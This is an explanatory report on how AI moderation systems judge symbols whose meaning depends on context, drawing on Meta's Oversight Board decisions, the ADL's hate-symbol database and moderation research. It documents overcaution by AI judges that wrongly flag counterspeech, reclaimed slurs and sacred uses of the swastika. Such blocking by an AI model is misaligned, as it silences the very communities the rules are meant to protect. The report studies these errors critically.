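# How AI Judges Should Treat Symbols Whose Harm Depends on Community and Context

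## Why can the same symbol be harmless in one place and hateful in another?

Many symbols are hateful in one setting and ordinary, friendly or sacred in another. The swastika is the best-known example, but slurs and other words, clothing colours, runes, gestures, numbers and emojis can all work this way. In this report, a symbol is context-dependent if its harm depends on who uses it, to whom, where and for what purpose. AI systems now make many of the decisions about such symbols, including whether a post stays up or a chatbot helps with a request. An AI judge is any AI system that decides whether content is harmful.

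Priyanka Sharma moved to Australia in 2018. For her first Diwali there, the Hindu festival of lights, she drew a swastika in front of her house as a rangoli, a traditional Indian art form, and invited the neighbours to celebrate. They asked her why she had drawn a hate symbol, the Australian broadcaster SBS reported in *'Don't confuse Nazi symbol with sacred swastika'*. Sheetal Deo, a doctor in Queens, New York, met a similar objection when her building's board sent a letter calling her "Happy Diwali" decoration offensive and telling her to take it down, according to *Asian faiths in America try to save sacred swastika corrupted by Hitler*, an Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post.

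In Ecuador, a Facebook user invited a friend to come along on a singer's next tour and called the friend "my cholo". Cholo is an old insult for indigenous and mestizo people from poorer backgrounds, and some of the people it targeted now use it with pride. Meta removed the comment as hateful conduct and restored it only after an appeal reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board grouped the case with four similar ones in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) and did not say whether software or a person first decided to remove the comment. Software can make this mistake. *Tool-MCoT* (2026), a paper on moderating images with captions, includes a birthday greeting that contains the n-word but is labelled as not hateful in the dataset. A model answering without a reasoning step labelled it "Racist". A version with reasoning and an image tool identified the athletic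 setting of the picture and labelled the greeting correctly.

The third case is a blue and white bandana. Boston's police read those colours as a sign of the gang MS-13, and the points system in their gang database gave Henri Salvador Gutierrez four points for wearing one. A tattoo of 503, El Salvador's telephone code, added eight more, and ten were enough to list him. Police had also arrested him with a knife in the company of alleged gang members, but that counted for less than his appearance. *Unmasking the Boston Police Department's Gang Database*, a Note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that an immigration judge found the basis for the listing so flimsy that Gutierrez left immigration detention. The authorities later connected him to a suspected gang crime that took place shortly after his release. So the bandana was poor evidence even about a man who may well have belonged to a gang.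 New York's police training materials include twelve "gang" colours, among them white and gray, according to NYCLU, a civil liberties group in the state.

The last example is the number 88. H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, so white supremacists use 88 to stand for HH, or "Heil Hitler". The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that tracks antisemitism and extremism, explains this code in its hate-symbol database entry *88*, which also lists two harmless uses. Ham radio operators send 88 to mean "hugs and kisses", and several well-known NASCAR drivers have raced under the number, so it appears on many car stickers.

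### Convention and purpose

The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention explains how one mark can have two meanings without either being a mistake. *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a convention as a practice that solves a co-ordination problem within a community, where the particular solution is arbitrary. Radio operators can send 88 as a warm goodbye because other operators know what it means, and neo-Nazis can sign off with the same digits because other neo-Nazis know the letter code. No one can therefore say what 88 means without knowing which community is using it.

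But members of the same community can read a symbol differently. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from communities targeted by three slurs to annotate posts containing those slurs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Viewers from outside a community also bring their own conventions. Sharma's neighbours, for example, were correctly applying theirs.

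Convention determines what a symbol can mean, and the speaker's purpose determines what they are doing with it on a given occasion. *Pejorative Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a slur, which is a symbol whose conventional purpose is to derogate people, from slurring, which is an act a person performs. Either can occur without the other. A Nazi salute in front of a Jewish person arguably slurs that person without words, and the friend in Ecuador received a slur but was not slurred.

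Written rules have trouble with this because they need a fixed basis for deciding what is hateful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* lists four things a definition can rest on: the harm done, the content, the type of words, or the dignity of the target. A rule based on types of words is easy to automate, but it will penalize the friend. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy behind the Ecuador removal, mixes the approaches. It defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", but permits them in self-reference, or to condemn or report, where the speaker's intention is clear. Where the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. The US Coast Guard faced a simpler version of the problem in November 2025, according to Religion News Service's *The Coast Guard's fumble on Nazi emblem shows the symbol needs understanding* (2025).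 It changed its label for the swastika from "hate symbol" to "potentially divisive symbol", then changed it back after an outcry. Neither label can distinguish Sharma's doorstep from a neo-Nazi's flag, because both apply to the shape regardless of context.

### Using a symbol and mentioning it

A hateful symbol can also keep its hateful meaning in content that isn't hateful. Philosophers call this the difference between use and mention. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to refer to the fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to pairs of real statements. In one pair, the first person writes that Jews are born greedy, and the second repeats those words to refute them, writing that the charge that Jews are born greedy comes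 from medieval stereotypes.

Quoting a threat to report it, condemning a slogan, teaching a class about Nazi propaganda and showing a swastika armband in a war film are all cases of mention. Sharma, by contrast, was using her Diwali swastika sincerely, under a different convention. A judge therefore has to work out both which meaning the symbol has and whether the speaker is using or mentioning it, and may get one right and the other wrong.

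Mention is hard to spot online because people often leave out the quotation marks, and photographs have none. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the counterspeech against hate for use. When asked only whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the counterspeech, give or take five percentage points. The first mistake seems to lead to the second. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had failed to recognise as mention and under 5% of those it had recognised.

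### What kinds of AI judge there are

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited nine systems, mostly from 2024. All are commonly called "AI moderation", but they produce different kinds of output. The oldest kind of system is the classifier, a model trained to give a text a score. Perspective API, a widely used service that its owner is now retiring, scores text for qualities such as "identity attack", and the platform picks the cut-off. Guard models are language models built to label text or images as safe or unsafe, usually by harm category. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict and one of 14 hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma reads a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it.

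A general-purpose language model can do the same job if someone puts the policy in the prompt, so that the model gets the written rule when it makes the judgment instead of learning it in training. It can also explain its verdict, though the explanation may only repeat the rule. An AI assistant also acts as a judge whenever it decides whether to help with a request, such as one to design a Diwali card.

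The consequences of an AI judge's verdict depend on what the judge has been given the power to do. A platform's judge can remove a post or penalise the account behind it, up to a permanent ban. Meta's Oversight Board issued its first ruling on such bans in June 2026 and asked for a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). An assistant can refuse a request. Some judges pass cases to a human moderator, a school or the police, and others score another model's answers. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, gives yes-or-no outputs on whether a user's request is harmful, whether the model's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. If developers train a model on such scores, one judge's tendency to treat every swastika as suspect could spread to every product built on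 that model.

The power held by whoever interprets a symbol matters as much as their error rate. A platform can restore a comment it wrongly removed. One man in the Boston files received four points for wearing a brand of hat and two for being with listed gang members, which was enough at the time to label him a "gang associate". The government eventually deported him.

### Two kinds of mistake, and the base rate

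Over-enforcement means removing, refusing or punishing content that a correct reading of the rule allows. Under-enforcement means leaving up or assisting with content that a correct reading forbids. The false positive rate measures over-enforcement as the share of harmless items that a judge marks as harmful.

The same model can flag too much under one rule and miss most violations under another. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave models one narrow rule at a time. Under a rule against prominent offensive wording, which excused mild, joking and quoted uses, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of violations in a set of online comments but judged only 57% of all comments correctly, because it flagged so many that the rule excused. Under a rule against hostile intent, it caught 25% of violations but judged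 92% of all comments correctly. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Neither is its maker's newest model, and the answer key came from applying fixed formulas to GPT-4.1's ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Hostile intent was also rare in that sample, so a model could clear nearly every comment and still score high overall.

A symbol's base rate is how common its hateful use is in a given setting, before anyone examines the individual item. It varies enormously between settings. Speaking of the swastika, one interviewee told WTOP, a Washington news station, that during Diwali "you will see the symbol in every Hindu home" (*A symbol of peace*, 2024).

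Suppose a detector catches 95% of hateful swastikas and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It runs on 100,000 swastika posts from each of two communities, one where 1% of the posts are hateful and one where 60% are.

| | 1% hateful | 60% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Harmless posts | 99,000 | 40,000 |
| Hateful posts removed | 950 | 57,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 4,950 | 2,000 |
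| Hateful posts left up | 50 | 3,000 |
| Share of removals that are right | about 16% | about 97% |

The same detector is wrong in roughly five of every six removals in the first community and about one in thirty in the second. The share of removals that are right is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *c* is the share of hateful posts the detector catches, *f* is its false positive rate and *b* is the base rate of hateful posts. With these error rates, half of the removals are right when 5% of posts are hateful. To make 95% of removals right in the first community, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. A single accuracy figure for a swastika detector is therefore of little use without knowing where it will run.

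The arithmetic is harder in practice because error rates vary between communities. The systems that Chance and Chang audited, for example, agreed least with human annotators on the n-word. Base rates are also guesses about groups of people. Boston's database gave two points for each contact with someone already on the list, so every listing made the next one in the same neighbourhood easier. A high base rate produced this way partly reflects earlier decisions to list people.

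### Who pays for each mistake

Over-enforcement often harms the people the rule was meant to protect. After the Board raised the appeals, Meta restored the comment from Ecuador and other posts, including one in which a drag queen described herself with a Greek slur for gay men, and a Hindi video honouring a revolutionary whose name, Udaiya Chamar, contains a caste slur. Meta acknowledged in its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that it had removed all five posts in error. Only one was in English. In an earlier decision, on reclaimed Arabic words, the Oversight Board pointed out that online spaces matter most to groups that face persecution, so wrongly removing their posts does more harm than wrongly removing other people's.

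Under-enforcement also silences people. Slurs without any sign of a friendly purpose can intimidate users "in ways that inhibit online expression", as the Oversight Board put it in the same decision on Arabic words. Meta justifies its whole policy by saying that people speak more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. For many Jewish viewers the hooked cross evokes the Holocaust, whatever the person who drew it intended. The South China Morning Post reported that some Jewish leaders sympathise with the Hindu campaign to restore the swastika's sacred meaning, while others consider the symbol beyond redemption.

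Instructing an AI judge to allow reclaimed slurs can also make it more lenient toward derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy exempting reclaimed language, the model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

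## What do hate-symbol lists record, and how are they enforced?

Organisations often use a list to decide which symbols a rule against hateful symbols covers. The ADL publishes its list and warns readers to check the context, but it cannot control how they use it. Meta keeps its list secret and uses it to remove posts and penalise accounts. Much of what outsiders know about Meta's list comes from one Oversight Board decision, published in June 2025.

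### The ADL's database

The ADL opened its database, now called Hate on Display, in October 2000 with just over 70 symbols. When it was relaunched in 2014, it had 175 symbols and more than 950 images of them in use, according to the announcement quoted by Price (2014) in *Reference*. An NPR story reposted by Brewminate gave a total of 214 symbols by September 2019. The list has grown slowly since then and now has 231.

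An entry has a name, a picture and a short account of where the symbol came from and who uses it. Many entries also give alternative names, and some record whether the group behind the symbol is still active. The ADL sorts the entries under nine topics, including Ku Klux Klan symbols, numbers, racist hand signs and the marks of white supremacist prison gangs.

One alphabetical run of twenty entries shows how mixed the collection is. Four belong to one skinhead gang, the Hammerskins: a logo of crossed hammers, a hand sign made with crossed forearms, and two acronyms. Another is KABARK, short for "Konstantly Applied By All Regular Klansmen", which people are unlikely to type by accident. But the run also includes the Jera rune, a letter of an old European alphabet that non-racist Norse pagans commonly use today, and the English word "hate", which some white supremacists tattoo across their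 fingers.

All twenty carry the same label, "Hate Symbol". Only the text separates them, as when the ADL advises care with the Jera rune. A general notice also says that readers must evaluate every symbol "in the context in which they appear". Its example is "100%", which some white supremacists use to mean "100% white" and other people use as a number. An AI judge that received only the names and pictures would miss these warnings and have no reason to treat the rune differently from KABARK. A language model could at least take the warnings into account if it received the full entries.

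The ADL built the database to help police, teachers and the public recognise possible signs of extremists nearby. In 2019 it also planned a printed version for local police and school districts. A broad list suits that purpose, because a teacher who looks up a drawing on a pupil's notebook can then talk to the pupil. Software that deletes a post because it matches an entry does so without first talking to the person who posted it.

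### How the "OK" sign got in

The ADL's hardest listing decision probably concerned the "OK" gesture, with thumb and forefinger touching and the other fingers spread. In February 2017 an anonymous user of 4chan, a message board known for hoaxes, announced "Operation O-KKK", a plan to flood social media with the claim that the gesture spelled "WP", for "white power", and watch liberals fall for it. The campaign faded within days, revived in late April, and then spread widely. People on the right, including some white supremacists, began posing with the gesture to provoke a reaction.

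At this stage, the ADL declined to call the "OK" gesture a hate symbol. In *How the "OK" Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017, updated September 2018), it answered "Not quite" when asking whether the gesture had become a common white supremacist sign, and said that white supremacists who used it among themselves were generally joking. Mark Pitcavage, an ADL researcher, added that most hate symbols take months or years to catch on, and advised scepticism toward anyone presenting a big new one.

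The ADL had good reason to be wary, because the hoaxers were trying to get false entries accepted. They bombarded civil rights organisations and journalists with messages from fake accounts. One tried to persuade the ADL that white supremacists were drinking milk to display racial purity, and several media sites believed it. Others reported the rainbow flag as a hate symbol. Anyone who keeps a list of hateful symbols, or trains an AI judge on public discussion of what is hateful, can expect hoaxes like these.

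By 2019 some white supremacists were using the OK sign sincerely. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, flashed it at a court appearance that March. In September the ADL added it to its list of hate symbols, along with 35 other entries, including the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic cartoon. Pitcavage said in the ADL's press release, *"OK" and Other Alt Right Memes and Slogans* (2019), that the group pays special attention to symbols that show "staying power" and move from the internet into the real world. Oren Segal, who directed the ADL's Center on Extremism, told reporters that the ADL had hesitated "because 'OK' has meant just 'OK' for so long". According to Firstpost, he said it went ahead because there was now "enough of a volume of use for hateful purposes".

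The ADL's entry, *Okay Hand Gesture*, is mostly a warning against assuming that the gesture is racist. The ADL says that the overwhelming majority of uses simply express approval, and that the gesture is also used in yoga, in Hindu and Buddhist tradition and in American Sign Language. A reader needs other evidence before concluding that someone meant it as a white supremacist sign. According to the ADL, many people have been falsely accused of racism over the gesture since 2017. Observers have also misread similar gestures, such as the one in the "Circle Game", in which players trick each other into looking at a hand held below the waist.

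An opinion piece in The Federalist (2019), a conservative magazine, argued that listing the "OK" sign was a mistake. It accepted that hate groups can take over an innocent symbol, and gave the swastika as the leading example. But it argued that the Nazis had enough power to make their use of the swastika the dominant one, while hate groups' use of the "OK" sign was far from dominant.

The ADL and The Federalist disagree mainly about what should qualify a symbol for a list, and hardly at all about the facts. The ADL agrees that most uses are harmless, and The Federalist doesn't deny that hateful ones exist. The ADL lists a symbol if there is enough hateful use to be worth knowing about, while The Federalist would list it only if hateful use had become the main one. The ADL's test seems better for a work of reference, since The Federalist's would also remove "100%" and probably the Jera rune,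 and people who met those symbols in a hateful setting couldn't look them up. The Federalist's test is closer to what is needed for a rule that removes posts automatically, though the dominant use depends on the place, as the swastikas in Hindu homes show.

### What a list leaves out

Segal's "volume" counts hateful uses, but an AI judge also needs the number of harmless ones. Suppose white supremacists post a gesture 5,000 times a month. If everyone else posts it 50 million times, about one use in 10,000 is hateful. If everyone else posts it 500 times, 10 in 11 are. The gesture could earn an entry under the ADL's test in either case, and the entry would show that a hateful use exists but not what share of uses are hateful (the base rate).

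A symbol's absence from the ADL's list does not show that it is harmless. The ADL favours symbols that last, so a code that extremists invent and drop within a few months may never get an entry. Emoji codes, for instance, can change quickly.

The list also centers on the United States. In 2014 the ADL described it as a resource on the symbols of "domestic extremists in the United States", and Klan acronyms and American prison gangs still have their own topics. It includes some European material, such as the lambda of the Identitarians, a racist and anti-immigrant movement. None of the nine topics is specifically about caste hatred in India or ethnic violence in Africa.

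Section 86a of the German criminal code bans the symbols of outlawed parties and associations, including their flags, badges, slogans and greetings, but exempts uses such as art, teaching and news reporting. The ban depends on which organisation a symbol belongs to, whereas the ADL goes by who has been seen using it. According to the ADL's entry on the imperial German flag, some German neo-Nazis get around the ban by flying it as a substitute for the Nazi flag, although it originally had no racist or antisemitic meaning. A list based on observed use can include such a substitute, but the ban covers it only if an outlawed group has adopted it or it closely resembles a symbol already covered. German courts must apply the law's exemptions, while the ADL can only advise its readers to consider context.

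### Meta's three groups

Meta's list supports its policy on "dangerous organizations and individuals". The policy covers terrorist groups, criminal groups, hate groups, and ideologies that Meta bans outright. The public version lists Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism as banned ideologies. A designated symbol is one that Meta has put on its internal list because Meta links it to a banned group or ideology. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) disclosed that Meta sorts these symbols into three categories, which determine who reviews a post and what happens to the account that posted it.

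In the table, "ordinary review" means moderation at scale, where Meta applies standard instructions to huge numbers of posts. "Escalation" means sending a post to internal specialists for closer review. A "strike" is a mark against the user's account.

| Group | What it contains | How Meta reviews it | If the image has no caption or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (very short) | Notorious symbols that banned groups use "routinely and heavily" | Ordinary review treats the symbol as a violation in itself | Removal, plus a strike if the symbol is the main focus |
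| Second (much larger) | Symbols that appear mostly in connection with a banned group or ideology, such as the Kolovrat | Ordinary review treats it as a violation, except in allowed contexts such as political discussion | Removal, no strike |
| Third (very short) | Symbols linked to banned groups but also common in harmless settings, such as the Odal rune | Specialists decide on escalation, and need signs of a hateful meaning | Removal, no strike |

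In all three groups, a post that glorifies, supports or represents a banned group or ideology brings both removal and a strike.

This design is more careful than a single list of forbidden symbols. The second and third groups differ roughly by which use of a symbol dominates, which was The Federalist's question, and Meta reserves specialist review, its most expensive kind, for the symbols that most need it. But the design works only if each symbol is in the right group. If a mostly harmless symbol is in the second group, Meta will remove harmless posts every day without a specialist reviewing them first.

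The last column also fits poorly with the third group. Meta told the Board that it allows the Odal rune unless specialists find a hateful context, but also that it removes any third-group symbol posted without a caption or context. An uncaptioned photograph of the rune on an old farmhouse shows no sign of hatred, so it seems to be allowed under the first rule but banned under the second. Perhaps the removal rule applies only to posts that have already reached the specialists. The Board didn't resolve this, so a language model with this policy in its prompt would have no clear rule for such a post.

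Users have even less guidance, because Meta's internal rule is broader than its public one. Meta says publicly that it removes "unclear references" to banned groups and ideologies, which include unclear humour and positive or captionless references. Its internal definition of a "reference" also includes an "incidental depiction", such as a symbol in the background of a picture. By default, Meta removes a post when it can't tell what the user intended.

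### Three posts

Meta chose the three Instagram posts in the case and sent them to the Board as difficult examples, so they show how Meta and the Board reason, but not how often Meta misjudges symbols.

The first was a picture from April 2016 of a blonde woman with a scarf over the lower half of her face. Someone had added the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some pagans use. In the caption, the user took pride in being Slavic, called the Kolovrat a symbol of "faith, war, peace, hate and love", and hoped their people would "wake up". Meta considered the post a reference to white nationalism. A majority of the Board found that it also glorified white nationalism, because the talk of an army, an awakening and following dreams "to the death" could be read as a call to violence.

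A minority disagreed with removing the post at all. They argued that Slavic pride has cultural and historical meanings and isn't automatically linked to white nationalism. They also saw no direct risk of imminent violence, and thought Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of deleting it. They thought the case showed the danger of the "unclear references" rule, which lets a moderator remove a post based on a guess about what the user meant. The minority has a point about the words "Slavic pride" alone, but the majority's case depends on the combination of Slavic pride, the army and the symbol, which reasonable readers could weigh differently.

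Whether a post counts as a reference or as glorification can also affect the user's penalty. Under the rules Meta described, it gives the user a strike for glorification but only removes the post for an uncaptioned second-group symbol.

The second post, from October 2024, was easier to judge. It showed a woman wearing a necklace with an iron cross bearing a swastika, and a T-shirt printed with an AK-47 and the words "Defend Europe" in Fraktur, a typeface with some Nazi associations. White supremacists and other anti-migrant groups use that slogan. The caption repeated it as a hashtag and included an Odal rune among hearts, a flexed bicep and characters arranged to form a rifle. The rune comes from an alphabet that much of Europe used until the seventh century, and the Nazis later appropriated it. The Board accepted that each cue might not be a violation by itself, but found that together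 they explicitly glorified white supremacy.

The third post showed the same rune, but Meta left it up and the Board agreed. The artist had drawn the rune twisted around a sword and added a quotation from Ernst Jünger on how blood relates to fate. Jünger was a German nationalist writer who fought in both world wars and criticised the Nazi party. The caption gave some early history of the rune, left out the Nazis' use of it, called it a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family", and offered prints for sale. Meta found the quotation hard to assess. A sword can suggest violence, but the Board held that one such indicator isn't enough. The artist hadn't mentioned Nazism or any other banned ideology, though omitting the Nazi period might look suspicious.

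The Kolovrat post also shows that listing a symbol doesn't guarantee enforcement. Meta treats second-group symbols as violations in ordinary review, yet the post stayed up for more than eight years, until Meta selected it for the Board. Meta may have listed the Kolovrat some time after 2016, and fewer than 100 people had viewed the post, so it was easy to miss. But Meta's own policy experts finally removed it, after someone had gone looking for hard cases.

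### What Meta hadn't checked

Meta told the Board that it continuously updates the second group but had never completed a systematic audit of the first or third. Those two are the short ones, so checking them shouldn't be a large job, and they are where a wrong placement matters most. A symbol wrongly placed in the first group can lead to strikes against users as well as removed posts, while one wrongly placed in the third can escape ordinary review.

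The Board also found that Meta doesn't collect detailed enough data on how it enforces this part of its policy. This makes it hard to detect over-enforcement of a particular symbol, let alone compare error rates for that symbol across countries. The Board wanted Meta to determine a symbol's dominant use from evidence, including research on how people use it across languages and regions. The ADL's database can't provide this information, and Meta, with billions of posts, is better placed than anyone to gather it.

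Geography is a problem for Meta's list too. The Board asked Meta to make sure the list covers hateful ideologies outside the West, and pointed to an earlier case about South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board's own consultation was also geographically narrow. The posts concerned Germany, Serbia, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, but 95 of the 100 public comments came from the United States and Canada, and one came from Europe.

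### How image-matching banks multiply a mistake

Meta keeps collections of images and videos it has already judged, called Media Matching Service banks, and uses software to find the same material across Facebook and Instagram. *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta's reply to the Board, explains that the banks hold both violating and non-violating content and that each bank follows a particular policy. If a new post matches an image in a bank of violating material, Meta can act on the post without a fresh judgment.

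Matching works well for an attacker's own video of a terrorist attack, which Meta bans whatever the caption says. But it handles context-dependent symbols badly, because a match shows only that two pictures are the same. Matching can't distinguish a neo-Nazi from a historian who posts the same drawing of a rune.

It also means that one error can remove many posts. Suppose users have shared an image 10,000 times, 9,000 of them harmlessly. A moderator who misjudges one of those posts and puts the image in a bank can cause 9,000 wrongful removals, and more as people upload it again. The Jünger drawing could have led to this kind of error. About 25,000 people had viewed it, and buyers of the prints might well post their own pictures of it. If someone had banked it by mistake, the next person to share it could have lost the post, however innocent the caption.

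The Board therefore asked for a system that detects when a designated symbol leads to a "spike" in removals of harmless content. Meta answered in August 2025 that it already had one. After an earlier Board case about a cartoon of Colombian police, it had built a check for banked items that start matching many non-violating posts. Staff then review the item again and can remove it from the bank. Meta said this check also covers symbols.

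That meets only part of the request. The check tracks individual images, and a rune can appear in thousands of different photographs, each with a handful of matches, so the errors could be numerous without any one image producing a spike. A symbol that Meta wrongly removes at a steady rate might not produce a spike either. The check also doesn't cover posts that a human moderator or a classifier removes without using a bank. To find those errors, Meta would need to count removals and successful appeals by symbol.

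### What Meta has done since

The request about spikes was one of four recommendations, none of them binding. The other three were to publish the internal definition of "references", to create an evidence-based process for adding, grouping and regularly auditing symbols, and to explain publicly how the list works, including when a user gets a strike.

Meta promised to carry out only the first in full. On the audit, it said it would assess whether a clearer process was feasible and consider how symbols might come off the list. It already had a removal process for organisations, based on changed behaviour. Under Meta's *DOI Policy Update 2024* (2024), a group seeking removal must have given up violence and hate, must not be on certain US government lists, and must no longer serve as a symbol of violence or hate. Without a similar process for symbols, a group could in principle leave Meta's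 list while its emblem stayed on.

Meta said it would weigh the transparency of publishing an explanation against "protecting the integrity of our internal systems". It had earlier refused to publish its full list of the most dangerous groups because, it said, bad actors could use the list to evade enforcement and publishing it might endanger staff. The evasion argument has some force for a full list of symbols, since a neo-Nazi who knew that one rune was on it could switch to another. The argument is much weaker for the criteria and the penalties. Telling people that Meta removes a post showing an uncaptioned Kolovrat without issuing a strike doesn't help anyone evade enforcement, and the Board has now published this information.

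Progress since then has been slow. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's next update, was published in March 2026. In its appendix, Meta marked all four recommendations "In Progress", but for three of them it had still committed only to assessing feasibility. It was also still considering whether to name apartheid as a banned ideology. By late November 2026, Meta's public rule, *Dangerous organisations and individuals*, still didn't include the internal definition of "references" that Meta had promised fifteen months earlier.

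Meta has begun to publish a general measure of over-enforcement, which it calls "enforcement precision". The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. If precision has its usual meaning, the share of removals that are correct, roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. But the figure combines every kind of violation, so precision for symbols could be far lower without changing it much. If designated symbols made up 1% of removals and only half of those removals were correct, a precision of 91.4% on everything else would still give an overall figure of 91%.

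## What context should a model weigh, and how?

Meta sends the Odal rune to specialists because the rune alone does little to establish its meaning. A specialist, or a model doing the same job, has to look for contextual cues, which are facts beyond the symbol that help determine what it means. The table lists eight, starting with the one closest to the symbol.

| Cue | What it can reveal | How easy it is to fake | Privacy cost |
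|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the image or text | Whether the symbol sits among weapons and slogans or among lamps and sweets | Easy, but the fake changes what viewers see | None beyond reading the post |
| Caption | Purpose, such as selling, celebrating or condemning | Very easy | None beyond reading the post |
| Thread | What the post answers, and how other people took it | Harder, because other people write most of it | Some, since the judge reads other people's posts |
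| Community's own rules | What members usually mean by the symbol | Hard for a newcomer, easy for a group that writes its own rules | Low, unless membership is itself revealing |
| Speaker | Whether they belong to the group the symbol concerns, and what they usually post | A claim is easy, a long posting history is not | High |
| Audience | Who might feel threatened, and who knows the joke | Hard at first, but anyone can copy the post elsewhere | Medium, since it can expose friends and memberships |
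| Country and language | Which convention probably applies | Location is easy to disguise, fluent slang is harder | Low for language, higher for location |
| Date | Festivals, recent events, and whether a hateful meaning existed yet | Hard, because the platform records it | Almost none |

Viewers also see the cues nearest a symbol, which limits what anyone gains by faking them. If a neo-Nazi surrounds a rune with a museum label, most viewers will see the post as a museum label. But a false claim about where the speaker lives can fool the judge without changing what viewers see. It therefore makes sense for a judge to start with the cues nearest the symbol and look further only if it still can't decide, which also intrudes less on privacy.

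### Reading the whole post

Moderators don't always see even the nearest cue. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a single post with eight images of text to swipe through. President Javier Milei had just attacked "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech, and the poem urged readers to protest. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". Puto and trava are slurs for gay men and trans women, and some of the people they target have reclaimed them.

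According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, no user had reported the poem, but Meta's software picked out the second image and sent it to a human moderator, who couldn't see the other seven. The moderator removed the image, and the user's account got a strike. The user appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta restored the image and withdrew the strike only after the Board took up the case. The fourth image also contained "puto", but the software missed it, so the rest of the poem, including that slur, stayed online.

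The Board asked Meta to let moderators see every image in a carousel. In Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), the company promised only to assess whether this was feasible. It said that reviewers can judge many images in isolation, that longer reviews could cause backlogs, and that it might limit the change to specialist teams. The extra time is a real problem for human moderators but a much smaller one for a language model, which can read eight short texts in seconds. A model will still make the same mistake, though, if the platform passes it one image at a time.

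### The dispute over intent

Ordinary reviewers who saw the whole poem might still have removed it, because Meta also limits what they may conclude from a post. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't ask them to infer intent, since "divining intent for hate speech invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". They may consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the content", as in a post saying "I denounce the use of" a slur. The Board answered that people state their intentions in far less formulaic ways. It found the poet's intent clear from the whole post, even though the poet expressed it through artistic language and references to Argentine politics. It wanted reviewers to be free to draw such conclusions.

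Meta's worry is reasonable, because thousands of reviewers guessing at motives will guess differently, and probably more generously about people like themselves. Even the careful readers of this poem didn't quite agree. Meta's experts thought it condemned Milei's government by borrowing the language of anti-gay rhetoric. The Board accepted that as a possible reading but put more weight on the poem's attack on indifference, including the indifference of self-described allies who feel free to use the slurs but won't march. Both readings lead to the same verdict. A judge only had to decide whether the slurs attacked gay or trans people, which they clearly didn't over the full eight images, and not exactly what the poet meant.

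One way to meet both concerns is to let the judge infer intent but require it to cite the words or images that support the inference. A moderator can infer a poet's intent from the rest of the poem, but would only be guessing from the poet's profile picture. A language model can provide such a citation for every verdict, though the citation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. One model will probably be more consistent than thousands of reviewers, but if it has a bias, such as misreading a certain kind of irony, it will repeat that mistake wherever the irony appears.

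### Captions, threads and community rules

In tests, giving a model more context has often failed to improve its judgments. For *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) collected 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo, and had models judge each meme alone and then with the text of the post it came from. With the text, Gemini 3's accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. It caught 60% of the hateful memes, up from 42%, but also raised more false alarms. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL each became slightly less accurate. Three smaller models had produced the initial labels, which people then checked, so a model's score could partly reflect its similarity to those three.

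Results for threads are just as uneven. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that gave models article titles or previous comments. In some, the added context raised F1, a score out of 100 that balances catching hateful content against raising false alarms, by 2 to 6 points. In others, it barely helped or made results worse.

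Context probably helps most when a comment means little without it. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), every model missed the toxicity of "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the prompt explained that the comment was about a Serbian politician struggling in an interview. Across the whole test, models caught a larger share of toxic comments, by an average of 12 percentage points, when the prompt included a short description of the video or post. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old.

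Reading the thread doesn't always settle what a comment means, either. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labelled just under 3,000 Reddit comments, reading each one within a short run of replies. The annotators still often disagreed, and many of the apparent disagreements turned out to be defensible readings of the same comment.

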